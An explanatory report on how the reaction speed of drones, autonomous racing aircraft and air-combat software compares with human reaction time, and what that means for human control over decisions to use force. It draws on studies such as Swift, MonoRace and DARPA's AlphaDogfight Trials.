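# Drones and aircraft that react faster than people, and what this does to human control

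## Reaction time, decision time and the human's place in the loop

Some drones, aircraft and air-defence weapons sense an event and respond to it before a person could notice it. A small quadcopter corrects its balance hundreds of times a second. Some air-defence guns and missiles have an automatic mode in which they track an incoming weapon and fire at it without anyone pressing a button. Engineers wanted this speed mostly for flying and aiming, where it causes little argument. The argument is over who or what decides to use force against a particular object in the sky, and how long a person has to make that decision or stop it.

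Reaction time is the time from a signal appearing to a person's first movement in response. Latency is the equivalent delay in a machine, from the sensor receiving a signal to the motor or control surface responding. Both describe quick responses such as steering, dodging and aiming. Judging whether to use force is a different task that usually takes much longer, and neither measure includes it.

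### One drone, six steps

As an illustration with round numbers, suppose a propeller-driven attack drone is flying at 50 metres per second (180 km/h) towards an ammunition depot that has a radar, a gun and a small crew. If the radar detects the drone 5 kilometres away, the crew and their machines have to complete six steps in the 100 seconds before impact.

1. **Detect.** The radar registers an echo that stands out from birds, treetops and rain.
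2. **Track.** Software joins successive echoes into a path with a speed and a heading. One echo gives only a position. An antenna that turns once every four seconds needs twelve seconds to deliver four positions.
3. **Identify.** Someone or something settles what the object is and whose it is. It could be an enemy drone, a drone of the crew's own side coming home, or a light aircraft whose pilot is lost.
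4. **Decide.** A person, or a rule that a person wrote earlier, settles whether to shoot.
5. **Fire.** The gun swings round, the fire-control computer works out where the drone will be when the shells arrive, and the gun shoots.
6. **Check the result.** If the drone is still flying, the crew goes back to an earlier step with less distance left.

The decision window runs from the moment the crew can recognise the threat to the last moment a response still works. If the track takes 12 seconds to form, and the gun has to open fire before the drone comes within 1 kilometre, the crew has at most 68 seconds to identify the drone and decide whether to fire. Milliseconds matter very little in those 68 seconds, though they matter a good deal when the gun is aiming.

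### Three loops, one inside another

The steps above (detecting, tracking, identifying, deciding and firing at one target) make up the engagement loop, which lasts seconds to minutes. The control loop runs inside it, repeatedly sensing and correcting to keep an aircraft flying as intended. Each pass takes milliseconds. If the drone's autopilot needs 5 milliseconds for each correction, it makes 20,000 of them on its way to the depot. The command loop runs around both and takes hours to days. In it, commanders and governments decide what forces should do, such as whether the depot gets a gun, which aircraft the crew may shoot at and how to respond after the attack.

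The slowness of the outer loops has little to do with equipment. In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, a posthumous collection of his briefings, the American fighter pilot and strategist John Boyd gave as a principle of command that each level, from the platoon to the whole theatre of war, has its own cycle, which lengthens as the number of events a commander must consider grows (Boyd, 2018). Boyd gave no durations for these cycles, and the ones given here are orders of magnitude.

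Speeding up one loop does not speed up the next. A better autopilot makes the drone harder to hit, but it does not help the crew find out whose drone it is. Software can shorten the larger loops in other ways. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an American national security outlet, cheap drones and automatic target recognition have cut the time from sensing a target to shooting at it in Ukraine from days to minutes. That is a commentator's broad estimate, not a measurement, but a reduction is plausible because much of the older delay came from people passing pictures and messages to each other, which software can do.

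### What the person can still do

Military writers classify weapons by the human's position relative to the engagement loop. The labels are easier to tell apart if one asks what the person can do during the attack and what happens if that person does nothing.

| Arrangement | What the person can do during the attack | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve or refuse this particular attack | The machine does not fire |
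| Human on the loop | Stop the machine | The machine fires |
| Human out of the loop | Nothing | The machine fires |

The same ten-second delay causes opposite errors under the two arrangements. If a person in the loop is slow to approve a shot, it comes late or not at all, and a depot may be destroyed, whereas if a person on the loop is slow to intervene, the weapon fires without anyone having checked the shot. A supervisor who cannot act within the decision window is therefore effectively out of the loop.

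An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, whether a human is on the loop or out of it. The Cipher Brief describes one example, Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, which its designers meant to detect and destroy Russian drones in the air without a person approving each intercept. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (2023) allows "operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems" to select and engage targets in time-critical defence, for instance when a base faces a saturation attack, meaning more incoming weapons than the defender can handle one at a time.

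Having a human in the loop can also become a formality. Ukraine's Avengers software picks out up to 12,000 enemy objects a week from drone and camera footage, and people then validate the targets. At that peak rate, a new object appears about every 50 seconds. A single analyst on duty would have 50 seconds to check each one, while thirty analysts sharing the work could spend 25 minutes on each. Both arrangements would count as having a "human in the loop", despite the difference in how much checking a person could do.

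### How fast people react

Simple reaction time is the least time a person needs to respond, with only one signal to wait for and one response to make. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) reports that in the nineteenth century Francis Galton measured times of less than 190 milliseconds for young people responding to something they saw. Recent large studies report longer times, and the times differ markedly between laboratories, partly because the computers researchers now use for the test add delays of their own. A quoted reaction time can therefore include delays from the monitor and keyboard.

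*A Comparative Study on Visual Choice Reaction Time for Different Colors* divides reaction time into receiving the signal, processing it, deciding and moving. In *Stimulus-dependent deliberation process leading to a specific motor action*, people pressed a key on average about 265 milliseconds after a right-pointing arrow appeared on a screen. Electrodes on the scalp recorded a response over the visual part of the brain at around 110 milliseconds, roughly two-fifths of the way through the reaction time. The visual response came at much the same moment when the same people did a task that called for deliberation about a coloured word, so any time deliberation added came after the visual response.

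With several possible signals, each needing its own response, people slow down in a regular way. The British psychologist William Edmund Hick described the pattern in 1952, and textbooks now give Hick's law as

RT = a + b · log₂(n + 1)

Here RT is the average reaction time and n is the number of equally likely signals. The constant a is the time taken by steps that do not depend on the choice, such as the eye's response and the finger's movement, and b is the time each extra bit of uncertainty adds. The "+ 1" accounts for the possibility that no signal comes, since a person waiting must decide whether to respond as well as how. Both constants vary with the person, the task and the amount of practice.

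If a = 0.2 seconds and b = 0.15 seconds, the reaction takes 0.35 seconds with one option, where the logarithm is log₂ 2 = 1. With seven options, the logarithm is log₂ 8 = 3 and the reaction takes 0.65 seconds. Going to fifteen options adds only 0.15 seconds, because the time grows with the number of doublings, not the number of options.

The American psychologist Ray Hyman extended the result a year later to signals that are not equally likely. Reaction time then depends on the average uncertainty, the sum of p · log₂(1/p) over all the signals, where p is the probability of each. Two equally likely signals give an average of 1 bit. If one of them comes 99 times in 100, the average falls to about 0.08 bits and people react faster overall, but they still respond more slowly to the rare signal than to the common one. A radar operator who is watching for hostile aircraft but sees friendly ones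 all day is in the same position.

In all of these experiments, unlike in air defence, the subject knows every possible signal beforehand, and each signal is perfectly clear and has one correct response.

### Expert drone pilots and the 220 milliseconds

The usual comparison figure for people flying drones is about 220 milliseconds, from Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza's *Human-Piloted Drone Racing* (2021). They recruited 21 men through a local drone-racing association in Switzerland, all with at least a year of experience and at least two official races. The pilots wore eye-tracking glasses and flew in a simulator that professionals also use for training. Each pilot flew five two-minute runs on each of two figure-of-eight tracks, as fast as he could without crashing. Both tracks had ten gates, but one was flat and the other had changes of height. The runs produced 1,277 valid laps.

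From the recordings, the researchers calculated the angles of the pilot's gaze and the drone's thrust relative to the direction of flight. They then shifted one record against the other in one-millisecond steps, up to two seconds either way, to find the best match. The two matched closely (a correlation of 0.83) when thrust lagged gaze by 220 milliseconds, so the pilots looked into the turn before they directed the thrust into it.

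*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) compares this 220-millisecond figure with the 40 milliseconds of its autonomous racing drone, Swift. That is a reasonable comparison of steering delays, and Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza note that 220 milliseconds is in line with simple reaction times. But nothing in their experiment surprised the pilots. The track was familiar after the first lap, and the analysis left out the two seconds before and after every collision, so the figure applies only to flying that was going well. Airline and fighter pilots take longer to react to an unexpected warning.

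The eye-tracking also shows how pilots manage to race despite such a delay. On average, they first looked at a gate 1.5 seconds and 16 metres before reaching it, so they were predicting their path and correcting it as they flew. In laps that ended in a collision, they first looked at the gate later than in clean laps. The study cannot show that looking late caused the crashes, but the result fits the idea that looking ahead early enough matters at least as much as reacting quickly.

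### The delay of a satellite link

A pilot flying an aircraft from another continent by satellite faces a further delay. A geostationary satellite sits 35,786 kilometres above the equator, and radio waves travel at about 299,792 kilometres per second, so the picture from the aircraft takes at least 0.24 seconds to go up to the satellite and down to the pilot. The pilot's command makes the same trip back, which brings the signal delay to at least 0.48 seconds. Adding a human reaction time of 0.22 seconds makes the total at least 0.70 seconds, in which an aircraft flying at 90 metres per second covers 63 metres.

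This is the minimum delay physically possible, and compressing the video, encrypting it and relaying it through ground stations all add to it. For years the US Air Force dealt with the problem by having a crew near the runway handle take-off and landing of its Predator and Reaper drones over a direct radio link, while crews in the United States flew the rest of the mission. Satellites in low orbit greatly reduce the minimum delay. At an altitude of 550 kilometres, the travel time for picture and command together is about 7 milliseconds.

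Nobody could balance a quadcopter with a half-second delay in the control loop, so the stabilising happens on board. The same delay makes little difference in the engagement loop, where it is less than one per cent of the depot crew's 68 seconds.

### Why identification takes so long

If the crew needs 30 seconds to identify the object on its radar, most of that time must go to something other than a choice reaction. The crew is choosing among perhaps five options. Under Hick's law with the constants above, a choice reaction would take 30 seconds only if there were roughly 10⁶⁰ equally likely options.

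The crew spends most of its decision time waiting for evidence that does not yet exist when the radar echo first appears. It needs several sweeps of the radar to see whether the object holds a straight course or wanders. An identification friend or foe system sends a coded radio query, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is poor evidence that it is hostile, since the transponder may be broken or switched off, and a civilian aircraft carries no military codes. The crew can also call on the radio and wait for an answer, ask a neighbouring unit whether it has a drone in the air, compare the track with known flight routes, or point a camera at the object and wait until it is close enough to make out, though any of these checks may be inconclusive.

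Swift's advantage over the pilots is in turning a clear signal into a movement. A faster processor helps less when the signal is unclear, because the machine still has to wait for the next radar sweep unless its designers let it act on less evidence. Better sensors shorten some waits, since an electronically steered radar can look at the same object many times a second, but they don't shorten the wait for a lost pilot to answer the radio.

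How long identification takes also depends on what else could be in the sky. An object dropping from a great height at several times the speed of sound is almost certainly a weapon, and its speed and path are enough to identify it as one. A slow, propeller-driven object at low altitude could be many things. A drone is therefore harder to identify than a missile, although it leaves the crew more time.

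### Boyd's loop, and the step that readers drop

The most influential account of speed in war came from air combat. Boyd, who taught fighter tactics and worked on the design of the F-15 and F-16, asked what makes one fighter beat another. He concluded that a pilot wants an aircraft that can change quickly, losing and gaining energy faster than the opponent's while turning inside it. He then extended this idea to conflict in general. Whoever wants to win should work at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better, get inside the adversary's cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action, which became known as the OODA loop.

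In Boyd's slides, a commander forms a picture of the situation and acts on it. If the other side has changed the situation in the meantime, the picture no longer fits, and neither will the next one. The commander starts to over-react and under-react, and the organisation becomes confused. So even where Boyd calls for speed, it works by disrupting the opponent's understanding as well as by letting one side shoot first.

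Boyd defined orientation, the second step, as the images and impressions of the world that a person's inheritance, culture, earlier experience and present circumstances together produce. He called it "the most important part of the OODA loop" because it shapes what people notice, how they decide and what they do. He was scathing about the habit of responding to failures of command with more sensors, computers and satellites, which he described as treating hardware as the solution. He also warned that rapid and varied action without harmony and initiative leads to chaos on one's own side.

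Boyd is partly to blame for the simpler reading of the OODA loop. As late as 1989 he described it as a plain sequence of four steps, according to an associate writing in *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* (Slightly East of New). He found that a simple circle was inadequate only in the early 1990s, when he needed a drawing for his last briefing.

*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) argues that armed forces hoping to use artificial intelligence to speed up the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) have focused on tempo and neglected orientation. Johnson argues that an observation means little until someone puts it in context. Machine-learning systems work from data about past cases and are detached from the political and human setting that gives a new case its meaning. He grants that they make some standardised work, such as logistics and sorting open-source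 intelligence, faster and more accurate, but he objects to treating that success as a substitute for judgement in situations that have not come up before.

Johnson's case is theoretical. It draws on Boyd, Clausewitz and ideas about complex systems, and he offers no trial that compares human and machine judgement on the same engagements. It is most convincing for the command loop, where the questions include when a state should stop fighting and what it is prepared to lose soldiers for. It is less convincing for the gun at the depot, because a commander could do much of the orienting the day before, by closing the airspace and keeping friendly drones on fixed routes, which would leave the crew or the machine little to interpret. Johnson's answer is that tactical decisions always have strategic effects, so nobody can treat the small ones as safe to automate. "Always" seems too strong, since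 shooting down a drone over a depot usually changes nothing beyond the depot. But shooting down a light aircraft that strayed into the closed airspace could have wider effects, and the commander's plan may not have allowed for it.

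## How fast a drone sees and responds

A drone's latency is made up of several smaller delays, and a faster processor shortens only some of them. Two drones that have raced human champions show where these delays occur. Swift, the University of Zurich's drone, has a latency of 40 milliseconds. MonoRace, a system from Delft University of Technology, flies with one camera and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, *MonoRace*, 2026).

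### From camera to propeller

The first delay comes from the camera. An ordinary camera takes pictures at fixed intervals, so something that appears just after one exposure isn't captured until the next. That wait can be up to 33 milliseconds for Swift's camera, which takes 30 pictures a second, and up to 11 milliseconds for MonoRace's, which takes 90. The exposure also takes time. MonoRace's camera has a rolling shutter, which reads the image row by row, so one edge of the image is slightly older than the other.

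Both drones then use a neural network to find the racing gates in the picture. On Swift's onboard computer, one pass through this network takes 40 milliseconds, longer than the interval between pictures. MonoRace saves time by predicting where the next gates should appear and giving the network only a 384-by-384-pixel square around them, 29 per cent of the full picture.

The software estimates the drone's position by comparing the corners of the gates in the image with a map of the gates. The drone keeps moving while the software processes the image, so the estimate is out of date by the time it is ready. MonoRace's software therefore corrects its estimate of where the drone was when the camera took the picture, then replays all the inertial readings since then to calculate where the drone is now. In a simulation with images arriving 17 milliseconds late, this cut the typical position error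 from 29 centimetres to 10.

Choosing a command is quick by comparison. Swift's control network does it in 8 milliseconds. MonoRace's network has only three layers of 64 artificial neurons and runs 500 times a second on the small processor that also drives the motors.

Finally, the motors have to change speed. In the Delft team's model, they have a time constant of 25 milliseconds, so a motor completes about 63 per cent of a commanded change in that time and 95 per cent in about 75 milliseconds. The quadcopter then has to tilt so that its propellers push it in the new direction. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021), which had quadcopters swerve round a pole at increasing speeds, includes the time for this rotation when calculating the maximum speed at which they can make the swerve.

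### Why a 500 Hz controller does not react in 2 milliseconds

Bahnam and colleagues' controller runs at 500 Hz, issuing a command every 2 milliseconds, and they point out that it can go from zero to full throttle from one command to the next. But it issues five or six commands for every camera image, and between images its only new information comes from the inertial sensor.

The drone can start to correct for a gust of wind within the next few commands, because its gyroscope takes 2,000 readings a second and detects the disturbance almost at once. If someone moved a gate, though, the commands would stay the same until the software had processed a new picture. The response would take about 49 milliseconds, counting an average of 6 to wait for a picture, 17 for the image to come through, 1 for the next command and 25 for the motors. This estimate is rough because the 17 milliseconds is the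 delay the team assumed in simulation, and the total leaves out the time the drone needs to tilt.

The latency reported for the drone Swift has a similar problem. Kaufmann and colleagues give it as 40 milliseconds, but waiting for a picture (up to 33 milliseconds), finding the gate (40) and choosing a command (8) can take 81. The reported figure probably describes a faster process that combines inertial readings with visual features and updates the position estimate 100 times a second.

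MonoRace does not react to objects other than gates, such as a bird or another drone in its path, because its image software detects only gates. The controller receives no information about other objects, however often it runs.

### The speed at which a drone can still dodge

How much latency matters depends on how far ahead the drone can see and how hard it can turn. Suppose it flies at speed v, without slowing down, towards an obstacle that its sensors first detect at distance d. It will arrive after d/v seconds. For the first τ seconds, the latency, it carries on as before. Then it accelerates sideways at a constant rate a, which takes it ½at² to the side in t seconds. If it has to move aside by a distance r to get past, then ½at² = r, so the sidestep takes √(2r/a) seconds. The latency and the sidestep must both fit into the time before arrival, and the highest speed at which they do is

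v = d / (τ + √(2r/a))

At a sideways acceleration of 20 m/s², about twice that of gravity, a drone takes 0.224 seconds to sidestep half a metre, whatever the latency.

| Latency | Top speed if first seen at 5 m | Top speed if first seen at 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| 220 ms (expert pilot) | 11.3 m/s | 22.5 m/s |
| 40 ms (Swift) | 19.0 m/s | 37.9 m/s |
| None | 22.4 m/s | 44.7 m/s |

When an obstacle is detected at 5 metres, cutting the delay from the pilot's to Swift's raises the top speed by 7.7 m/s. Engineers could not eliminate Swift's remaining 40 milliseconds completely, but even doing so would add only another 3.4 m/s. Doubling the sideways acceleration would add more, raising Swift's top speed from 19.0 to 25.2 m/s. Detecting the obstacle from further away helps most. A human pilot who notices it at 10 metres can fly slightly faster than a drone with no latency that detects it at 5.

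The formula overstates the drone's speed limit because it assumes full sideways acceleration from the first instant, with no time for tilting. It also leaves the drone moving sideways as it passes the obstacle, which could be a problem in a forest. If the drone has to stop moving sideways by then, it must accelerate for half the sidestep and brake for the other half, which takes 2√(r/a). In the 5-metre example, this lowers Swift's limit to 14.0 m/s and the limit with no latency to 15.8 m/s. The formula also assumes that the obstacle stands still. If the obstacle is approaching, v is the closing speed, so the drone itself must fly slower than v.

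### Event cameras, radar and the shrinking gain

The braking version of the formula comes from Falanga, Kim and Scaramuzza (2019), in *How Fast Is Too Fast?*, an analysis of how latency, sensing range and acceleration together limit a robot's safe speed among static obstacles. They used it to compare ordinary cameras with event cameras, in which each pixel independently sends a signal when the brightness it measures changes. There are no frames to wait for, and a still background produces almost no data. They also threw objects at a quadcopter carrying an event camera to test whether it could detect and avoid them. A 2020 paper from the same laboratory reported a delay of 3.5 milliseconds and successful dodges of objects closing at up to 10 metres per second.

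Engineers have shortened the delay since then. In *Towards Low-Latency Event-based Obstacle Avoidance on a FPGA-Drone*, Bonazzi, Vogt and colleagues (2025) measured an end-to-end delay of about 2.14 milliseconds, including 1 millisecond to collect events and 0.94 for the neural network. By the simple formula, cutting the delay from 3.5 to 2.14 milliseconds raises the allowable speed in the 5-metre example only from 22.0 to 22.1 m/s, so shortening it further would add very little speed.

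*RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (Mandaokar and Rinner, 2026) applies the braking version of the formula to a drone that sees 2 metres ahead, accelerates sideways at 10 m/s² and needs 0.8 metres of clearance. The drone could safely fly at up to 3.38 m/s with a single ordinary camera (26 milliseconds of latency), 3.43 m/s with a stereo pair (17 milliseconds) and 3.49 m/s with an event camera (7 milliseconds). Cutting the latency by almost three-quarters therefore raised the safe speed by about 3 per cent.

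Mandaokar and Rinner chose radar instead, for its range and because it works in darkness and smoke. Radar also measures an object's approach speed directly, from the shift in the echo's frequency, whereas a camera needs several pictures. They fitted a car radar to a 2-kilogram quadcopter and threw balls at it, the smallest about the size of a tennis ball. Processing each radar frame took just under 14 milliseconds on a cheap hobby computer. The software took a median of 61 milliseconds more to go from first tracking a ball to triggering a dodge. They call this the decision latency, though the software decides only whether the predicted paths come too close. The sidestep takes 0.33 seconds at the drone's maximum acceleration, so processing a radar frame accounts for only about 3 per cent of the time between detection and safety.

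The drone dodged every ball in 20 tethered flights indoors and 39 free manoeuvres outdoors, while hovering or flying at up to 5 m/s, with closing speeds of up to 14.6 m/s. The task was narrow, as all the balls came straight at the drone. The software also filters out anything moving over the ground at less than 1 m/s, which includes slow walkers as well as walls and trees. Detection was less reliable in a separate test with the drone stationary. The smallest ball triggered the command to dodge in 94 per cent of 50 throws in good light, but in only 70 per cent of 30 throws in smoke.

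For larger aircraft at longer range, tens of milliseconds make little difference. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) describes a camera system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. The system can reliably track an object only when it covers about 14 pixels, so its maximum range is roughly 163 times the object's size. It can track a six-rotor drone from 287 metres and a larger winged one from 525 metres, leaving 14 and 13 seconds respectively in a head-on approach. A human pilot's 220-millisecond delay would take up less than 2 per cent of either. By the same rule, the system could reliably track an object 25 centimetres across only within 41 metres, where the delay starts to matter again.

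### Swift against three champions

Drone racing offers the best direct comparison between machines and people at high-speed flying. In first-person-view racing, pilots wear headsets that show the drone's camera view and steer through a course of gates at over 100 km/h. When universities began holding autonomous races in 2016, the top speed was 0.6 metres per second (about 2 km/h). In 2019, the fastest autonomous drones still took almost twice as long as a professional pilot to complete a course.

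Swift closed that gap in races flown in 2022, and Kaufmann and colleagues published the results the following year. Its opponents were Alex Vanover, Thomas Bitmatta and Marvin Schaepper, all national or international champions, and each had a week to practise on the track. Each lap was 75 metres long and had seven gates, and the first drone to complete three laps won. Swift won 15 of the 25 races: five of nine against Vanover, four of seven against Bitmatta and six of nine against Schaepper.

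The effect of latency is clearest at the start, where competitors only have to respond to a sound. Swift took off 120 milliseconds before the human pilots on average. Its fastest race beat the best human time by half a second, so the quicker start can explain only about a quarter of the margin. Swift gained much of the rest in tight turns, where it flew a shorter line. The humans were faster on some parts of the course. Their cameras refreshed four times as often as Swift's, but Swift had an inertial sensor that measured accelerations a pilot on the ground cannot feel.

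Only two of Swift's ten defeats came from being slower than its opponent. In four it hit a gate, and in four it collided with the other drone. Swift ignored its opponent and always flew for the best expected time, even with a comfortable lead, while the human pilots slowed down when safely ahead. The pilots could also keep flying after a crash if the drone still worked, which Swift hadn't been trained to do.

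### MonoRace in Abu Dhabi, April 2025

TU Delft's own account of MonoRace points out that the Zurich researchers controlled the conditions of Swift's races. But in the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League's first drone championship, the organisers designed the drones and the track. They allowed each autonomous drone one camera and an inertial sensor, and banned outside help with positioning. Each race was two laps of a course with 11 gates, whose openings were 1.5 metres across.

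MonoRace won the time trial for autonomous drones and then beat three human champions in a knockout tournament. It finished its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59, while the best human time of the tournament was 19.14. The victory looks less commanding in the full results, which list no finishing time for any of the three humans in their heats against MonoRace, or for MonoRace in the final.

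The team brought several control networks to Abu Dhabi, trained with different balances of speed and caution, and named each after its best time in seconds. Bahnam and colleagues published the results of all their real flights:

| Network | Average time when it finished | Flights finished | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| M16 | 16.56 s | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| M17 | 17.28 s | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| M18 | 18.76 s | 8 of 12 | 67% |
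| M19 | 19.56 s | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| M22 | 22.03 s | 7 of 9 | 78% |
| M23 | 23.69 s | 38 of 43 | 88% |

The fastest network had the highest crash rate, but it flew only four times and finished once, in the semi-final. One success in four is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 1 and 81 per cent. There is more evidence for the general pattern that faster networks crashed more often, since the four fastest together finished 19 of 30 flights and the two slowest finished 45 of 52. Even that comparison is rough, because the team kept repairing and improving the drone between flights.

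Simulation gave little warning of these crashes. M16 finished 94 of 100 simulated flights, because the simulator did not accurately reproduce the drone's errors in estimating its own position. In hard turns, forces and vibration pushed the accelerometer beyond its limit of 16 times gravity. Its readings became nonsense, the position estimate drifted and the drone hit a gate. Both of M17's crashes happened this way. After the team had the software replace the bad readings with predictions from a model of the drone, M17 finished its next three flights. Two other crashes followed interference in a camera cable. In one, three-quarters of the images were corrupt, and the drone flew more than 25 metres without a usable image, passing through one gate before hitting another. A shorter latency would not have prevented any of these crashes.

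### The human win of January 2026

The following season's championship ended with a best-of-nine contest between MinChan Kim, a South Korean world champion, and a drone from TII Racing, the team of Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. According to DroneDJ's *Humans vs. AI drones*, TII Racing's drone had flown the fastest autonomous lap of the championship at 12.032 seconds, followed by the Delft team's at 12.832 seconds.

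Kim won 5–4. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) reports that he often let the machine take an early lead and flew clean laps behind it, which helped him when the machine crashed. In the deciding heat, the machine clipped a gate and could not recover. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a senior researcher at the institute, named recovery as the difference between the two sides. She added that lighting that differs from training can upset the camera, and that disturbance from a nearby drone can make the machine lose control. The article appeared on the institute's own website, which makes its account of the drone's weaknesses more credible.

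Neither the 2025 tournament nor a single contest that went to the ninth heat shows whether people or machines are better. Speed seems to have decided few of these races. Swift's defeats, MonoRace's final and Kim's victory mostly depended on which drone stayed in the air.

### What a known track leaves untested

The software in Swift and MonoRace starts each race with a map of the gates, which makes latency much less of a handicap because the gates don't move. The software can use the drone's position 17 milliseconds ago and its movement since then to calculate where a gate is relative to the drone, without a new image of the gate. This correction does not work for an object that can change course in those 17 milliseconds, or that the camera has not yet detected.

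The vision software is also specific to racing. MonoRace's software relies on square gates to find corners and measure distance, whereas human pilots adapt to gates of other shapes without training, as Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge. Swift's software needs the surroundings to look much as they did in training. People also adjust the drones between flights. After a crash or repair, the Delft team flew a lap with one of its safer networks to recalibrate the camera angle. The team's control network is based on one that European Space Agency researchers developed for spacecraft. A team member told the agency that they had also retuned the network between runs of the final tournament (ESA, 2025).

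Avoiding other aircraft is also difficult. In a four-drone race in 2025, MonoRace flew into another team's drone because it could not detect it. A year later, the Delft team won the main multi-drone race, and DroneDJ credited it with collision avoidance. But Dajani describes a four-drone race at the same championship in which two drones hit gates almost at once, a third spiralled off course, and only one finished. If this was the race Delft won, its drone had few others to avoid.

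Some newer systems skip the separate steps of finding gates and calculating a position. The *Drone Racing* page of Zurich's Robotics and Perception Group describes work from 2025 in which the group trained a single network to turn raw camera pixels directly into flight commands. The network learned to point the camera towards visually detailed parts of the scene, although its designers had not rewarded it for doing so. This could reduce the dependence on square gates, but the network still learned on a racetrack, where gates are the only things in view that matter and all call for the same response.

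## Software pilots in air combat

A racing drone can rely on a map of the gates, but software in air combat has no such map because its opponent moves and shoots back. Since 2020, engineers in the United States and Sweden have let software fly fighters in mock combat, first in a simulator and later in real aircraft. Several countries have also fired missiles from uncrewed jets. Software now does far more of the flying than it did in 2020, and these tests give some evidence on whether it now also decides when to fire.

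### What a quick reaction is worth

In a dogfight, two aircraft turn within sight of each other, and each tries to point its gun at the other. Suppose a fighter flying at 200 metres per second follows its opponent round a turn at 20 degrees a second, which takes a force of about 7 g. If the opponent reverses the turn, a pilot with a reaction time of 0.22 seconds lets the nose swing another 4.4 degrees in the wrong direction, while a machine with a latency of 0.04 seconds lets it swing 0.8 degrees. A gun has to point within about a degree of the target, so the pilot has lost a shot that the machine may still have. Real aircraft have to roll before they can reverse a turn, which gives an alert pilot some warning.

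Beyond visual range, pilots find each other by radar or infrared and fire guided missiles, and a reaction time of 0.22 seconds matters far less. A missile that averages 1,000 metres per second takes 40 seconds to cover 40 kilometres, and 0.22 seconds is about 0.5 per cent of that. Detecting the opponent first matters much more. If two fighters approach each other at 300 metres per second each, the one whose sensors reach 10 kilometres further gets 17 seconds of extra warning, about 76 times the reaction time.

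The missile's range matters too, and so does when the pilot fires. Firing early gives the target room to turn away and outrun the missile, while waiting brings the pilot within range of the target's own missiles. Software might make this choice better than a person does, but its advantage would come from weighing distances and speeds well rather than from reacting faster, since either would have seconds to decide.

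### AlphaDogfight, August 2020

The best-known victory of software over a fighter pilot happened in a simulator. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials as a preliminary to a larger programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE). *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) gives the organisers' account. Eight teams wrote software to fly a simulated F-16 against a single opponent, using only the gun. On the last day, Heron Systems, a company outside the usual circle of defence contractors, beat Lockheed Martin's software by 16 kills to 4 and went on to face a human pilot.

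The human was an Air National Guard pilot with the call sign Banger, who had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's course for weapons instructors. He flew in a virtual-reality headset, which fighter pilots do not usually train with. The two fought five times from starting positions that favoured neither side, and Heron's software won all five. It usually won at the merge, when the two aircraft first pass each other. Banger got through the early passes only in the fifth fight, by manoeuvring hard out of the plane in which the aircraft were circling. He never hit the software's aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*.

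Lockheed Martin's runner-up also won 5–0 against a weapons-school graduate. Its developers, Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain the rules of the simulator in detail. There were no bullets. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was inside a cone 2 degrees wide in front of its nose, at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet (about 150 to 910 metres). At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

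(3000 − d) / 2500

so a close shot did more harm than a distant one. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or it sank below 1,000 feet. If neither had lost after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

### How much of the win came from speed

The simulator accepted only 50 commands a second, so the software could act once every 20 milliseconds. That interval is 11 times shorter than a human reaction time of 220 milliseconds. This is a real advantage, but far smaller than the millionfold one implied by Air & Space Forces Magazine, which credited the software with making adjustments on a "nanosecond level".

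An estimate from the damage formula shows that steady aim mattered far more than the head start. If two aircraft, each with one unit of health, fly straight at each other with a closing speed of 400 metres per second, they cross the gun's range in 1.9 seconds. An aircraft that keeps its opponent in the cone all the way does 0.95 units of damage, almost enough to destroy it in one pass. An aircraft that gets its opponent into the cone 0.22 seconds late still does 0.94 units, because it loses that time at long range, where hits do little damage. An aircraft whose aim wanders, so that it is on target only half the time, spread evenly over the pass, does 0.48 units.

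According to Aviation Today (2020), Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who co-hosted the broadcast, called the software's aim "superhuman". Speed contributes to aim, since a controller that corrects 50 times a second can keep a moving target inside a narrow cone better than a person who corrects a few times a second. That speed comes from the control loop, so a human pilot could have it too if software steadied the gun.

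The software's aim also depended on information that no real fighter has. Fifty times a second, the simulator gave the software the opponent's exact position, speed, orientation and remaining health, wherever the opponent was. DeMay and colleagues list this perfect information among the trials' unrealistic features. They also designed Banger's display to match it, so the software had no more information than he did. The software could use the numbers directly, but he had to read them off symbols in a headset during a fight.

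Heron's software probably also benefited from ignoring the risk of collision. Air Force training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other and limit the angles from which they may attack with the gun, which rules out head-on gunfire. The software did not have to follow these rules, and accurate head-on attacks were its main strength. Banger at first flew as he had been trained to, then tried to adapt. In the head-on example above, an aircraft that turned away at 2,000 feet would do only 0.15 units of damage, less than a sixth of what it could do by continuing until 500 feet.

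Pope and colleagues show how software comes to fight this way. Their software learned by trial and error, with rewards for good results, and switched between three styles of flying. The developers rewarded one style for getting behind the opponent, where a human pilot would want to be. They rewarded the other two instead for pointing the nose at the opponent from any direction, and both learned to attack head-on. They also penalized these two for being shot at and for flying too low, but not for nearly hitting the other aircraft.

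The five fights don't show how much each advantage contributed. DeMay and colleagues do not report repeating the match with a delay added to the software, errors added to its data or the training rules imposed on it. The evidence suggests that the software's aim mattered more than its reaction time, and that perfect data and the freedom to fly straight at another aircraft helped its aim a good deal.

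### The X-62A and the score nobody has published

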